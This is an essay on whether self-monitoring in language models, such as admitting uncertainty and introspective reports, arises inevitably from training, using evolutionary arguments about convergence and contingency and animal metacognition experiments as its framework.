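# Is self-monitoring a convergent outcome of training or a contingent accident?

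## What is self-monitoring, and what is being asked about it?

A system self-monitors when it tracks its own states, knowledge or errors in a way that can change what it does or says. People do it when they reread an email because a sentence felt wrong, or decline to guess a date they aren't sure of. Some artificial systems also do versions of it, including the large language models behind chatbots. Nobody has settled whether training produces this capacity in any capable system or only when particular data and training methods supply it. The question is about a function that researchers can measure, and answering it would not show whether any of these systems has experiences.

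The higher heating value of coal coke is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. When asked for this value, one model answers 28.0 without hedging, while another answers that it is not certain without checking a reliable table. Both models lack this fact, but the first gives a wrong answer that a reader cannot distinguish from a correct one.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, use this pair of replies to show how they grade a test of 6,000 factual questions. They instruct every model to answer only if it is confident, then measure its accuracy and its hallucination rate. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly, rather than partly correctly or not at all. A model that gives 40 right answers and 45 wrong ones on 100 questions, and abstains on the other 15, has an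 accuracy of 40% and a hallucination rate of 45/60, or 75%.

In practice, a model's hallucination rate can change without a similar change in its accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2026), the firm that runs the test, put the hallucination rate of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, while accuracy rose by only 4 points. On a later version of the question set, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate of any model, 4%, but not the highest accuracy. Model size does not explain the pattern either. In *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of six Arabic-centred models, all six mostly abstained when they could not answer correctly, whereas two of the three frontier models in the comparison mostly guessed. This is an early hint that greater capability does not by itself lead models to admit ignorance.

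Asking a model to monitor itself is not enough to make it do so either. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. That disagreement is good evidence that the model did not know. Its probabilities must already have been spread across different dates, but this did not stop it from answering.

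### Monitoring and control

Psychologists call what is missing there metacognition, which means monitoring one's own cognition and using the result to control it. In the scheme that Nelson and Narens proposed in 1990, which *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) adapts for language models, an object level does the task and a meta-level oversees it. Monitoring gives the meta-level information about how well the task is going. Through control, the meta-level adjusts what the object level does, such as by having it check a step or withhold an answer. Either can occur without the other. For example, a student might monitor without controlling by handing in an answer despite sensing that it is shaky, or control without monitoring by skipping every question with a number in it.

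Models show signs of both. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on terms for things that do not exist. Models made up a meaning 33.4% of the time when asked what a term meant, but wrongly said the thing existed only 16.2% of the time when asked whether it did. So for a fair number of terms, the models seem to have had a usable signal that the thing was fictitious and defined it anyway. However, the models that abstained most on invented terms also tended to abstain more on real ones, which looks more like a general reluctance to answer than recognition.

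The same doubt applies to any comparison of abstention rates alone. Two older models in *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, described the same share of the test's subjects correctly, 38.80%. Llama hallucinated on 30.00% and Gemma on 58.67%, because Llama abstained more often. The totals don't show whether Llama abstained on the questions it would have got wrong or was just less willing to answer in general. GPT-6 Astra's record is somewhat better evidence of real monitoring, because its accuracy went up, while a general reluctance to answer would have lost it some right answers too. However, if the model also knew more, that could have offset some of the loss.

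Researchers now use the word "metacognition" loosely. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, finds it applied even to a plain instruction to review an answer and revise it. It is therefore useful to ask of each finding, as the book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests, what exactly the system monitors, how anyone knows, and whether the result then controls anything.

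### Four capacities

The coal coke example concerns the ability to know when one is likely to be right. The evidence for this ability is a match between the system's confidence, however the system expresses it, and its correctness.

Self-monitoring can also mean predicting one's own behaviour. To test this, researchers can ask a model which of two gambles it would pick in some situation, then put it in that situation and compare its choice with its prediction. A system could be excellent at this and still be very bad at judging whether its answers are correct, just as people who are often wrong can still predict what they will say.

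A language model's internal states are its activations, the temporary numbers it computes as text passes through a stack of layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers into another. Activations differ with every text, whereas the weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed while the model runs. An experimenter can alter the activations partway through the stack. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, does this by concept injection, adding a vector (a list of numbers) that represents a concept, such as text in capital letters, and asks the model whether it notices anything. Researchers dispute whether a correct "yes" counts as introspection, meaning a report on one's own internal states produced by a process that depends on those states.

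A model checks its own work when it writes out a solution, rereads it and repairs a bad step. This kind of self-monitoring requires no access to anything hidden, because the working is in the text and the model can check it as it would check anyone else's.

All four differ from knowledge of one's circumstances. Suppose a model reads an email from an implausible company, finds a password conveniently placed in the next file, and concludes that somebody is testing it. This is an inference about the world, and any attentive reader of the same files could draw it. A model can also learn facts about itself from outside. Lindsey points out that a model may accurately describe itself as a transformer-based language model (the transformer is the standard design) because it was trained to say so, without inspecting its own workings.

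### Self-models, privileged access and second-order representation

A self-model is a system's internal representation of itself, which it uses to predict or steer its own behaviour. It can be out of date. In 1979, the psychologist John Flavell distinguished what people know about their abilities in general from what they sense about the task at hand. Someone can know that they are bad at mental arithmetic and still not notice that they have got a particular sum wrong. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) formalises Flavell's account.

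Privileged access is self-knowledge that could not come from the input or from watching the system from outside. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, use hunger as an example. You know you are hungry without observing yourself, while everyone else has to go by your face, your words or a measurement. For a language model to have privileged access to a quantity, they require that an observer with only the model's input and output texts cannot reliably recover it, and that the model can, because its internal states encode it.

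A self-report can easily fail these conditions. Sampling temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word. Comsa and Shanahan, in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), reported a model that correctly identified its own temperature after writing a sentence, which fits the lightweight definition of introspection they favour. Song and colleagues then showed, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), that such reports follow the style of the sentence. Whatever the true setting, the model generally reported a high temperature after being asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one after being asked for a "factual" sentence. A different model given the same prompt and sentence judged the temperature no less accurately. This kind of comparison is most informative when the two models are nearly identical. *Language Models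 Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) counts a model's answers as introspective only to the extent that they predict its own word probabilities beyond what another model with nearly identical knowledge would predict.

Even privileged access is not enough to support the strongest claims. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever one number, the overall size of an internal state, passes a threshold. If tampering raises that number, the rule will detect tampering reliably, using information that nobody could get from the text. Yet the rule only responds to the number and represents nothing about itself.

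The rule lacks a second-order representation, which is a representation of another of the system's own representations rather than of the world, such as "this answer came from guessing". Taking activations as input does not qualify, since every layer of the network does that. Predicting one's own behaviour may not require a second-order representation either. Singh and colleagues note that a model could work out internally what it would answer and then read the requested detail off that answer, a process that outsiders cannot see but that involves no thought about the model's own thinking.

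One way to distinguish self-monitoring from a threshold on a number is to vary the number separately from the tampering it is supposed to indicate, by inflating the number without tampering and tampering without inflating the number. If the system's report follows the number, the system was only applying a threshold. It would also be some evidence of self-monitoring if the rest of the system used the signal, for instance to hedge an answer.

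The threshold rule monitors itself in the plain sense, because it tracks one of its own states and changes its output accordingly. Whether self-monitoring would arise again may therefore depend on how broadly the term is defined. Training could plausibly produce a threshold in many ways, but a representation of one's own reasoning requires much more.

### How a language model gets trained

The training recipe in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) is a convenient example because the data and intermediate model versions from every stage are public.

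Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. It starts with random weights and adjusts them so that the network gets better at predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, over up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text. Mid-training continues on a smaller, more selective set of text, in this case 100 billion tokens that favour mathematics, code and question answering. Further training on long documents then produces a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly but does not yet behave as an assistant.

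Post-training turns it into one. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce good responses to example prompts. For the Olmo models that reason at length, these examples include long written-out "thinking traces". Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a reward function scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, the reward can depend on correctness alone. For the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model, the base stages took about 47 days and post-training took about 9.

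Some researchers skip the examples and the pairs and apply reinforcement learning directly to a base model, an approach called zero-RL. It is the obvious way to find out what reward produces by itself.

### Calibration, hits and false positives

Calibration is agreement between the probabilities stated or implied for a set of predictions and how often they turn out to be right. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) traces the idea to Dawid's 1982 example of a weather forecaster. The forecaster's predictions of a 70% chance of rain are calibrated if it rains on about seven in ten of those days.

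A model can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence doesn't help a user find its errors. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. The first attaches 70% confidence to every answer, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the 30 errors. The second attaches 90% to fifty answers, of which 45 are right, and 50% to the other fifty, of which 25 are right. It is also perfectly calibrated, but 25 of its 30 errors are among the answers with 50% confidence, so a user knows which answers to check first. Liu and colleagues use the term "metacognitive sensitivity" for how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

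Detection is measured by a different pair of numbers, the hit rate and the false positive rate. Suppose an experimenter alters a model's activations on 50 trials and leaves them alone on 50 others. The hit rate is the share of altered trials on which the model reports a change, and the false positive rate is the share of untouched trials on which it reports one. A model that reports a change on 20 altered trials and 1 untouched trial has a hit rate of 40% and a false positive rate of 2%. It misses most changes, but when it does report one, it is usually right. A model that reports a change on 45 altered trials and 40 untouched trials has a hit rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 80%, so its reports barely distinguish the two kinds of trial. Lowering the threshold in a rule like the one Singh and colleagues describe tends to raise both rates, so a hit rate is nearly useless without the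 false positive rate.

### Inevitable given what?

An outcome is inevitable only given some starting conditions, an issue that comes up whenever biologists argue over whether evolution would repeat itself. Trained networks make it easy to see how much those conditions can matter.

A model that monitors itself perfectly might put its chance of being right on some question at 20%. Under ordinary exam marking, with one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and abstaining earns zero. Training that optimises for this score should teach the model to guess, and Kalai and colleagues blame marking of this kind for the hallucinations that survive post-training. Such marking also creates no pressure towards this kind of self-monitoring, because a model that always guesses scores just as well without knowing how likely it is to be right.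 Jackson and colleagues deduct a point for a wrong answer in their headline index. The same guess then earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points on average, and guessing beats abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds 50%.

The training text is also a condition. Human writing is full of people who doubt themselves, correct themselves and describe their own minds, and Lindsey warns that this shows models how to act introspective whether or not they are. Even zero-RL starts with more prior training than its name suggests. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and thinking traces in mid-training, so their base model had already been trained on written-out reasoning before RL began.

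Self-monitoring could be close to certain in one kind of network and a fluke in another, because networks start training from different places. One might learn a game from random play, another might learn to predict human text, and a third might learn to predict text and then be trained with rewards for correct answers. A claim that self-monitoring is inevitable therefore has to specify the kind of network, its training data, and the reward.

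## How do biologists tell a trait that had to evolve from one that happened to?

Biologists have argued over a similar claim for decades. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life to the distant past and letting it run again. He thought evolution would go down "a pathway radically different from the road actually taken". His main example was the Cambrian period, roughly 500 million years ago, when most of today's major animal groups appeared alongside many strange ones that soon died out. According to Gould, no biologist looking at those animals could have picked out the survivors by how common, complex or specialised they were. If survival was largely chance, and all later animals descended from the survivors, a replay would have produced different animals and probably no humans.

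Gould was vague about what the replay involves. In *Gouldian Arguments & the Sources of Contingency*, McConwell and Currie follow the philosopher John Beatty in finding two versions. In one, the tape restarts from exactly the same point, which would show how much chance alone can change the outcome. In the other, Gould changes something first, such as the course of the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, which would show how much the outcome depends on what came before.

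Gould's critics point to convergent evolution, in which separate lineages arrive at similar traits. Ichthyosaurs, which were reptiles, and dolphins, which are mammals, both evolved flippers. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris concludes that "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited". In *Evolution* (2010), he points out that bacteria and archaea, two very different groups of microbes, each evolved a motor for swimming. Both groups also adapted in similar ways to extreme heat and salt, which he thinks could make microbes on other planets more predictable than one would expect. George McGhee, who wrote a book reviewing convergence, argues that physics and geometry leave few ways to solve a functional problem. He predicts that any large, fast swimmers on Jupiter's moon Europa would look much like a porpoise or a shark.

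Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) answer in *Contingency and determinism in evolution* that this kind of prediction can be tested on Earth. In New Zealand, which had no native land mammals, evolution produced kiwis, moas, flightless parrots and a bat that lives partly on the ground, rather than animals that looked like the missing mammals. Each side could keep adding examples, so biologists need a way to decide which ones count.

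### What repetition can show

Powell and Mariscal (2015), in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, try to provide a way to tell these traits apart. They start by pointing out that Gould expected evolution to repeat itself to some extent, because related animals inherit the same machinery for building bodies, which makes some changes easier than others. Crustaceans, for example, have repeatedly turned their front walking legs into feeding appendages, using the same inherited developmental pathways. If their common ancestor had developed differently, this might never have happened.

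Powell and Mariscal use the term "Gouldian repetition" for cases where a trait recurs because selection acts on shared machinery that could easily have been different. They call all other repetition "true convergence". Only true convergence is evidence against Gould's view that evolution is contingent, and the two kinds can't be told apart from a list of repeated traits alone.

They also distinguish two senses of "contingent." An outcome is merely contingent if it depends on an event that might not have happened, however likely that event was. Life on Earth depends on nucleic acids, but asteroid impacts seem to create nucleic acids readily, so this dependence wouldn't make life rare. An outcome is radically contingent, the sense Gould's thesis is about, if it depends on events that would be missing from the vast majority of alternative histories. Like inevitability, radical contingency is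 relative to a starting point. A trait could be almost certain to evolve once complex cells exist, even if those cells were a fluke.

So the number of times a trait has evolved is weak evidence that it had to. Insects and spiders have evolved to mimic ants more than 70 times, but none could have done so without ants. On separate Caribbean islands, *Anolis* lizards have repeatedly evolved the same set of body types, and several biologists and philosophers have taken this as evidence against Gould. Powell and Mariscal disagree because the lizards, though separated by sea, all began with very similar developmental machinery, so the islands were not independent tests of whether those body types had to evolve.

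Repeated evolution of a trait supports a claim of inevitability only if it is evidence for three premises: the problem the trait solves is common, the problem has few good solutions, and selection can reach those solutions whatever a lineage has inherited. The crustacean legs are evidence for none of these. The need for the new appendage may arise only in animals with that sort of body, and the shared pathways may be the only reason that the options are few or that selection can reach this one.

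### Specificity, independence and scope

Powell and Mariscal propose judging each repeated trait on three scales.

Specificity is how detailed the repeated trait is. Blubber is more specific than insulation, which is more specific than "some way of keeping a stable temperature". Vague traits recur easily because many things qualify. Gould could accept that predator avoidance would evolve on any replay, because camouflage, speed and intelligence would all count. McGhee's prediction about Europa has this weakness. If he only means that fast swimmers will have spindle-shaped bodies, Gould would probably have agreed, and squid already show that such animals need to share little else with a shark. If he means that they will resemble porpoises in other ways too, his evidence comes only from vertebrates, which share a body plan.

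The less machinery two origins of a trait share, the more independent they are. Distance on the family tree is a rough guide, but distant relatives can still share very old genes, so the best evidence comes from disabling a gene and seeing what changes. Stickleback fish in isolated glacial lakes have repeatedly lost their pelvic armour by switching off the same gene, *Pitx1*, so these losses clearly have low independence. Ears evolved much more independently. Insects have evolved an ear with a vibrating drum more than 20 times, and vertebrates evolved a structurally similar one with radically different machinery.

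Scope is how common a trait's necessary conditions are, and it is limited by the rarest of them. Water-carrying vessels should be useful to large plants anywhere because the physics of water is the same everywhere, but a flower shaped for a hummingbird is useful only where there are hummingbirds.

Powell and Mariscal's best case is the image-forming eye. It is highly specific, requiring a particular arrangement of cornea, lens and retina. Camera-type eyes have evolved in vertebrates, molluscs, arthropods, cnidarians (the group that includes jellyfish) and even some single-celled organisms. The eye's scope is wide because light is almost everywhere and follows the same optical laws. Suitable materials also seem easy to find, since different lineages have made transparent lenses from a variety of proteins.

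The serious objection is that eyes, like the crustacean legs, may not have evolved independently in different lineages. Animals as different as flies and humans rely on versions of one gene, *Pax-6*, to trigger eye growth. The two types of light-sensitive cell also seem to go back to the common ancestor of nearly all animals with a left and a right side.

Powell and Mariscal answer that some shared machinery will nearly always turn up, so it disqualifies a case only if it causes the particular features that recur. *Pax-6* starts eye development, but gene manipulation studies show that it isn't responsible for the specific structures that make two eyes alike, and the common ancestor probably had the gene without having a complex eye. The light-sensitive cell is harder to dismiss. It may have originated only once, which could mean that it was a fluke or that it works so well that nothing replaced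 it. They leave that question open and claim only that once there are light-sensitive cells, complex eyes are a robust outcome.

That seems right to me as a standard of proof, and it is a demanding one.

Plants have evolved flowers specialised for beetles more than 20 times, and the flowers are fairly specific. They still fail this test because they could evolve only on a planet with beetles, which are, as far as anyone knows, a radically contingent product of life on Earth. A much smaller number of independently evolved eyes is therefore stronger evidence of a trait that had to evolve than all of those flowers.

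Powell and Mariscal's definition of contingency requires only that an outcome depend on improbable events, and barely specifies what kind. McConwell and Currie point out that natural selection can itself make outcomes contingent, because it can work only with the mutations that happen to arise, in the order in which they arise. They conclude that whether a convergence counts for or against Gould depends on the process that produced it. Calling a trait contingent is therefore not very informative without saying what it is contingent on.

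### Counting the failures

Lists of convergences leave out the lineages that could have evolved a trait and didn't. Sabre teeth evolved at least three times among the Carnivora and once each in two other groups of mammals, but Blount and colleagues point out that biologists rarely know how many other predators faced the same conditions and didn't evolve them. Even the eye looks less inevitable when such lineages are counted, because the vast majority of the roughly 70 lineages with simple eyespots never evolved a distinct lens.

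Powell and Mariscal reply that Gould's thesis concerns outcomes that would not recur in thousands of histories of life, so even a few true convergences in a single history are powerful evidence against it. This works as a reply to Gould, but it doesn't show that a convergent trait is inevitable. A trait that evolves in 5% of suitable lineages is far from a fluke, yet most suitable lineages don't evolve it. To establish inevitability, one has to know how often suitable lineages fail to evolve the trait.

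Wong (2019), in *The evolutionary contingency thesis and evolutionary idiosyncrasies*, looks at the opposite of convergence, traits and species that evolved only once. The platypus is a good example, since it lives in streams and ponds, which exist all over the world. Wong considers four explanations for such cases, which can also work together:

- The environment was unique in some way that is easy to overlook.
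- Selection failed to find the best form, or lacked the mutations it needed.
- Other forms solved the same problem equally well.
- An improbable event, such as a chance migration, sent one lineage down its own path.

Blount and colleagues' review illustrates the third explanation with woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur. Both extract grubs from wood, but they evolved different ways to do it. The woodpecker uses a beak and a long tongue, while the aye-aye uses its teeth and a long, flexible finger.

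Wong also suggests a way to score the evidence. Suppose researchers examine 100 traits in some region and find that 64 evolved once and 36 evolved repeatedly. If θ is the probability that the next trait they examine evolved only once, the likelihood of their data is proportional to θ⁶⁴(1 − θ)³⁶. This is highest at θ = 0.64, which Wong treats as the best-supported degree of contingency for that region.

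This simple calculation assumes that the observations are independent and that a convergence counts as much as a one-off, but Powell and Mariscal argue that some convergences count much more than others. Wong's formula can include different weights, but somebody still has to choose them. The result also depends on how finely researchers describe the traits. For example, flight has evolved many times, but pointed, stiff-feathered wings may have evolved only once.

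### Lenski's bacteria

The biologist Richard Lenski was already performing Gould's experiment on a small scale, though Gould thought nobody could. In 1988, Lenski founded 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single clone and began growing them under identical conditions. Since then, his laboratory has moved a hundredth of each population into fresh medium every day. Every 500 generations, it has also frozen samples that can be revived.

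After more than 65,000 generations, all 12 populations grew faster than their ancestor and had larger cells. Mutations had accumulated in many of the same genes, although rarely at the same position in the DNA. Here too, how much repetition biologists find depends on how specifically they describe the changes.

One change was a clear exception. The medium contains about 12 times as many molecules of citrate as of glucose, but *E. coli* normally can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, some cells in one population could. Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012), in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, traced the ability to a duplicated stretch of DNA. The duplication put a citrate transporter gene under the control of a promoter (a switch that turns genes on) that works when oxygen is present. None of the other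 11 populations has evolved the ability, even though it is highly beneficial in this medium.

The ability to use citrate could have come from a very rare mutation that might have occurred in any population at any time, or it could have depended on earlier mutations. To find out, Lenski's group used frozen samples to restart the population from 16 points in its history and let it evolve again, thousands of times in all. Citrate use re-evolved only in populations restarted from generation 20,000 or later, which suggests that something in the population's history had made it more likely.

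Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, inserted the key change into older strains, expecting it to become more useful over time. But it already seemed to give the original ancestor an advantage of about 1%, near the limit of what they could measure. It was harmful in 11 of 23 later strains, and in five of those it cut fitness by more than 20%. They suggest that early citrate users lost out to cells with much more beneficial mutations for growing on glucose, some of which then made citrate use harmful. In their account, citrate use could take hold only after further mutations had made it useful again and the competition had slowed.

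However, the one-in-12 result depends on how the *E. coli* are grown. In *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016) grew the bacteria with citrate as the only food, or with a little glucose or glycerol that ran out long before the next weekly transfer. They obtained 46 independent mutants that could use citrate, with the first mutations appearing in as few as 12 generations. Several of these mutants came from the strain Lenski had started with. The mutations they sequenced were of the same class as those in Lenski's population, and bacteria without the transporter gene never evolved the ability.

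Van Hofwegen and colleagues call the rarity in Lenski's experiment an artefact of its conditions. That understates Lenski's result, because history clearly mattered under those conditions. But they show that a trait can be a rare accident under one regime and a routine outcome under another, even from the same starting strain. The strain can matter too. A later letter, *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, notes that the strain behind most of the 46 mutants can already switch on a second transporter that efficient citrate use requires, whereas Lenski's strain needs an extra mutation to do so.

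### From lineages to training runs

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, proposed treating cases of convergent evolution, in which very different organisms evolved the same trait, as clues to pressures that would also shape advanced AI systems. He cautioned that every convergence depends on some deeper condition, as the shared shape of sharks and dolphins depends on both being vertebrates. This approach assumes that animals and AI systems face the same pressures. Researchers can avoid that assumption by applying the biologists' tests directly to training runs.

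A training run then corresponds to a lineage, and the question is whether runs that start differently develop the same capacity.

Independence is the hardest test for language models to pass. Two companies may train their models separately, but on much of the same human text and with nearly the same architecture. One model may also have been trained on the other's outputs, which is called distillation. If both models then produce similarly worded admissions of ignorance, they may be no more independent than the *Anolis* lizards. But as with *Pax-6*, the fact that nearly all language models are transformers matters only if the transformer design, rather than the problem being solved, produces the capacity. To test a suspected cause, such as text in which people express doubt, researchers could remove all of it and retrain the model, much as biologists disable a gene.

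In training, a capacity is accessible if gradient descent can find it. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts all of a network's weights in the direction that most reduces its error on the current examples. A capacity could be very useful when complete and never develop because a partial version of it doesn't help. So a model's lack of self-monitoring doesn't show that self-monitoring would be useless to it. The obstacle that delayed citrate use in bacteria for so long may be weaker in training, though. Useful mutations in different cells compete until one lineage displaces the other, whereas gradient descent can make many improvements to the same network at once.

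How widely a capacity appears depends on which data and rewards produce it. Suppose self-monitoring appears only in models trained on text in which people describe their own minds. Human text would then have the same role as the beetles. Even if every chatbot monitored itself, we could infer little about whether a system that learned from games or sensor readings would.

The trait has to be defined specifically, because "handles uncertainty well" is about as vague as "avoids predators". One model could hedge on medical questions because it has learned that they are hard, without tracking anything about itself. Another could estimate its own chance of being right on each question and abstain when the estimate is low. Their answers might look much alike, just as woodpeckers and aye-ayes both get grubs but by different means. To tell the two strategies apart, researchers would have to look inside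 the network or ask questions on which the strategies give different answers.

Researchers can repeat a training run with one factor changed, which nobody can do with the history of life. All the main designs from experimental evolution carry over. Training several networks on the same recipe with different random starting weights is equivalent to Lenski's 12 populations. Saved intermediate versions of a model serve the same purpose as his frozen samples, because researchers can resume training from each one and see when a capacity becomes likely.

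A third design is to give populations different histories and then put them all in the same environment. In one experiment, researchers took bacteria from each of Lenski's populations after 2,000 generations on glucose and moved them to maltose, another sugar. The populations differed greatly in fitness at first, but within 1,000 generations they had largely converged. From a survey of 51 evolution experiments, Blount and colleagues conclude that selection can often erase such differences, but less well the longer populations have been apart and the more their environments have differed. The equivalent in machine learning is to pretrain models on different data and then give them all the same post-training. If they all end up monitoring themselves, the choice of pretraining data probably wasn't decisive.

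Reruns also solve the problem of the missing failures, if researchers report every run. But pretraining a large model is expensive and can take weeks, so most reruns will have to use small models, and some capacities may appear only in large ones. Even if a capacity appeared in 12 out of 12 runs, its true rate could still be as low as 78%, since at that rate a streak of 12 would happen about one time in 20. And if all 12 runs used the same recipe, they wouldn't show how often other recipes produce the capacity.

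## Has self-monitoring evolved more than once in animals, and when does it pay?

Animals can't say when they are unsure, so the evidence for self-monitoring in other species comes from how they behave when they can skip a hard question. Researchers have looked for it in primates, a dolphin, rats, several kinds of bird and honeybees. If some of these lineages evolved it independently, that would be the closest analogue in evolution to repeating a training run.

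### The opt-out task

Most of this research uses some version of the opt-out task. Crystal (2019), in *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition*, describes the design that became the standard, which the psychologist Robert Hampton used with rhesus macaques in 2001:

1. The monkey sees a picture on a touchscreen.
2. The picture disappears for a while. The longer the delay, the harder it is to remember.
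3. The monkey chooses between taking a memory test and declining it. On some trials it has no choice and must take the test.
4. In the test, the monkey has to pick out the original picture. A right answer earns a favourite food and a wrong one earns nothing. Declining always earns a food that the monkey likes less.

A monkey that can tell when it has forgotten should decline tests more often after long delays, and it should do better on tests it chose to take than on tests it was forced to take. Suppose a monkey has forgotten the picture on 40 of 100 trials, and each test offers a choice of two pictures. If it has to take every test, it gets 60 right from memory and about 20 by guessing, so its accuracy is about 80%. If it declines the 40 tests it would have guessed on, it gets all the others right. If it declines 40 tests at random, its accuracy stays at about 80%, so a general reluctance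 to take tests doesn't explain better performance on chosen tests.

Hampton's macaques showed both signs. Researchers have since given similar games to many other species, and more recently to language models.

### Macaques, apes and a dolphin

Rhesus macaques have passed the widest range of self-monitoring tests. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) reviews one in which the monkey answers a memory question and then bets on its answer by touching one of two icons. The low-risk icon brings a small reward whether the answer was right or wrong. The high-risk icon brings a larger reward if the answer was right and a large loss if it was wrong. The monkeys generally chose the high-risk icon after correct answers and chose the low-risk icon more often after wrong ones.

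Cai, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection*, had four macaques bet on their answers with waiting time, on the principle that an animal will wait longer for a reward it expects. They calculated how well the bets separated right answers from wrong ones, adjusting for how good each monkey was at the task. A score of zero would mean the bets carried no information. All four monkeys scored above zero on both the memory and the perception task.

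Researchers have mostly used a simpler test with great apes. The experimenter hides food in one of several opaque tubes, sometimes in full view and sometimes behind a screen, and the ape can bend down to look through the tubes before it chooses. Chimpanzees, bonobos, orangutans and gorillas all look more often when they haven't seen where the food went. When looking takes more effort, they skip many of the unnecessary looks but still make the necessary ones. But individuals vary a lot. In the first study of this kind, three of the six chimpanzees searched more than they needed to.

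The opt-out results for apes are weaker. Orangutans and gorillas could either search for two grapes under one of several cups or take a cup that always held one grape. They tended to take the single grape when they lacked the information needed to find the two. But when they had to decide before the memory test began, only one animal in each experiment still opted out of the trials it was likely to fail.

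The evidence from dolphins comes from one animal in one of the earliest studies. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* (Eaton, Billette and Vonk, 2020) describes how it learned to press a left paddle for a tone of 2,100 Hz and a right paddle for any lower tone, down to 1,200 Hz. A middle paddle replaced the trial with an easy one. The dolphin used the middle paddle most for tones very close to 2,100 Hz, where it also slowed down and wavered between the paddles.

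### Rats, birds and bees

Crystal and Allison Foote adapted Hampton's design for rats in 2007. Each rat heard a noise lasting between 2 and 8 seconds and pressed one of two levers to classify it as short or long. The hardest noises to classify lasted 3.62 seconds (short) and 4.42 seconds (long). A right answer earned six food pellets, a wrong answer earned none, and declining the test earned three. Three rats declined difficult tests more often than easy ones, and difficulty reduced their accuracy more when they couldn't decline.

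Another five rats took the test 97.8% of the time, so Foote and Crystal counted them as evidence neither for nor against metacognition. They suggested that these rats had failed to learn what the options did. Putanumonit's *Metacognition in the rat (n.)* (2022), a blog post, offers a better explanation, which is that the rats lost nothing by declining so rarely. A correct answer earned six pellets and declining earned three, so even a rat that guessed, with a 50% chance of being right, would average as many pellets by taking the test as by declining it. The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether these five rats could monitor themselves, since they had no reason to act on what they knew.

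Later studies of rats have had mixed results. *Rats adaptively seek information to accommodate a lack of information*, a 2023 study, found that rats looked behind them much more often in a task that required information from there than in one that didn't. In a pilot study from the same year, *Rats did not show evidence of prospective information-seeking*, none of the four rats sought information in advance when it would have helped.

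The best recent evidence from birds concerns Eurasian jays, which hide food and have to find it again. In *Uncertainty monitoring in Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius)*, Loconsole, Schnell and colleagues (2025) put a jay's favourite food under one of two red cups and shuffled the cups once or three to four times. The jay could lift one red cup or a blue cup that always covered its second-favourite food. Seven birds completed 88 trials each.

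All seven birds chose the blue cup more often after the longer shuffle, but by very different amounts. Dolci went from 6.8% to 72.7%, while Godot went from 11.5% to 13.6%. Only Dolci and two others opted out on significantly more than half of the hard trials. When those three picked a red cup on a hard trial, they were right 80% to 83% of the time, while the other four did no better than chance.

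The three birds' above-chance accuracy on the hard trials they attempted doesn't rule out that they had just learned to avoid long shuffles. Loconsole and colleagues argue that it does, because birds that had only learned this would have scored at chance on those trials. But a bird that tracks cups well and skips most long shuffles at random would also be right most of the time when it tries. Removing the blue cup on some trials and checking whether accuracy falls would distinguish this from self-monitoring, but the experiment had no such trials.

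Studies of other members of the crow family have also found partial evidence of self-monitoring. Western scrub jays look into tubes more when they haven't seen the food go in, after a delay, and after someone has moved the food. Large-billed crows chose a safer payoff more often after answering wrongly, but showed no such pattern when they had to choose before seeing the test. Lambert and Osvath (2020), in *Investigating information seeking in ravens (Corvus corax)*, gave the tube test to five ravens, which looked into at least one tube on 95% of trials. The ravens looked almost as often when they had watched the experimenter hide the food as when they hadn't.

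The ravens failed by the usual standard. But when they had seen the food go in, they tended to look once, into the right tube, and when they hadn't, they averaged 2.2 looks. They seem to have known where the food was and checked anyway. Lambert and Osvath note that ravens raid each other's stores and sometimes pretend to hide food, so a raven often has good reason to doubt what it saw. Looking also took little effort, and the food was good.

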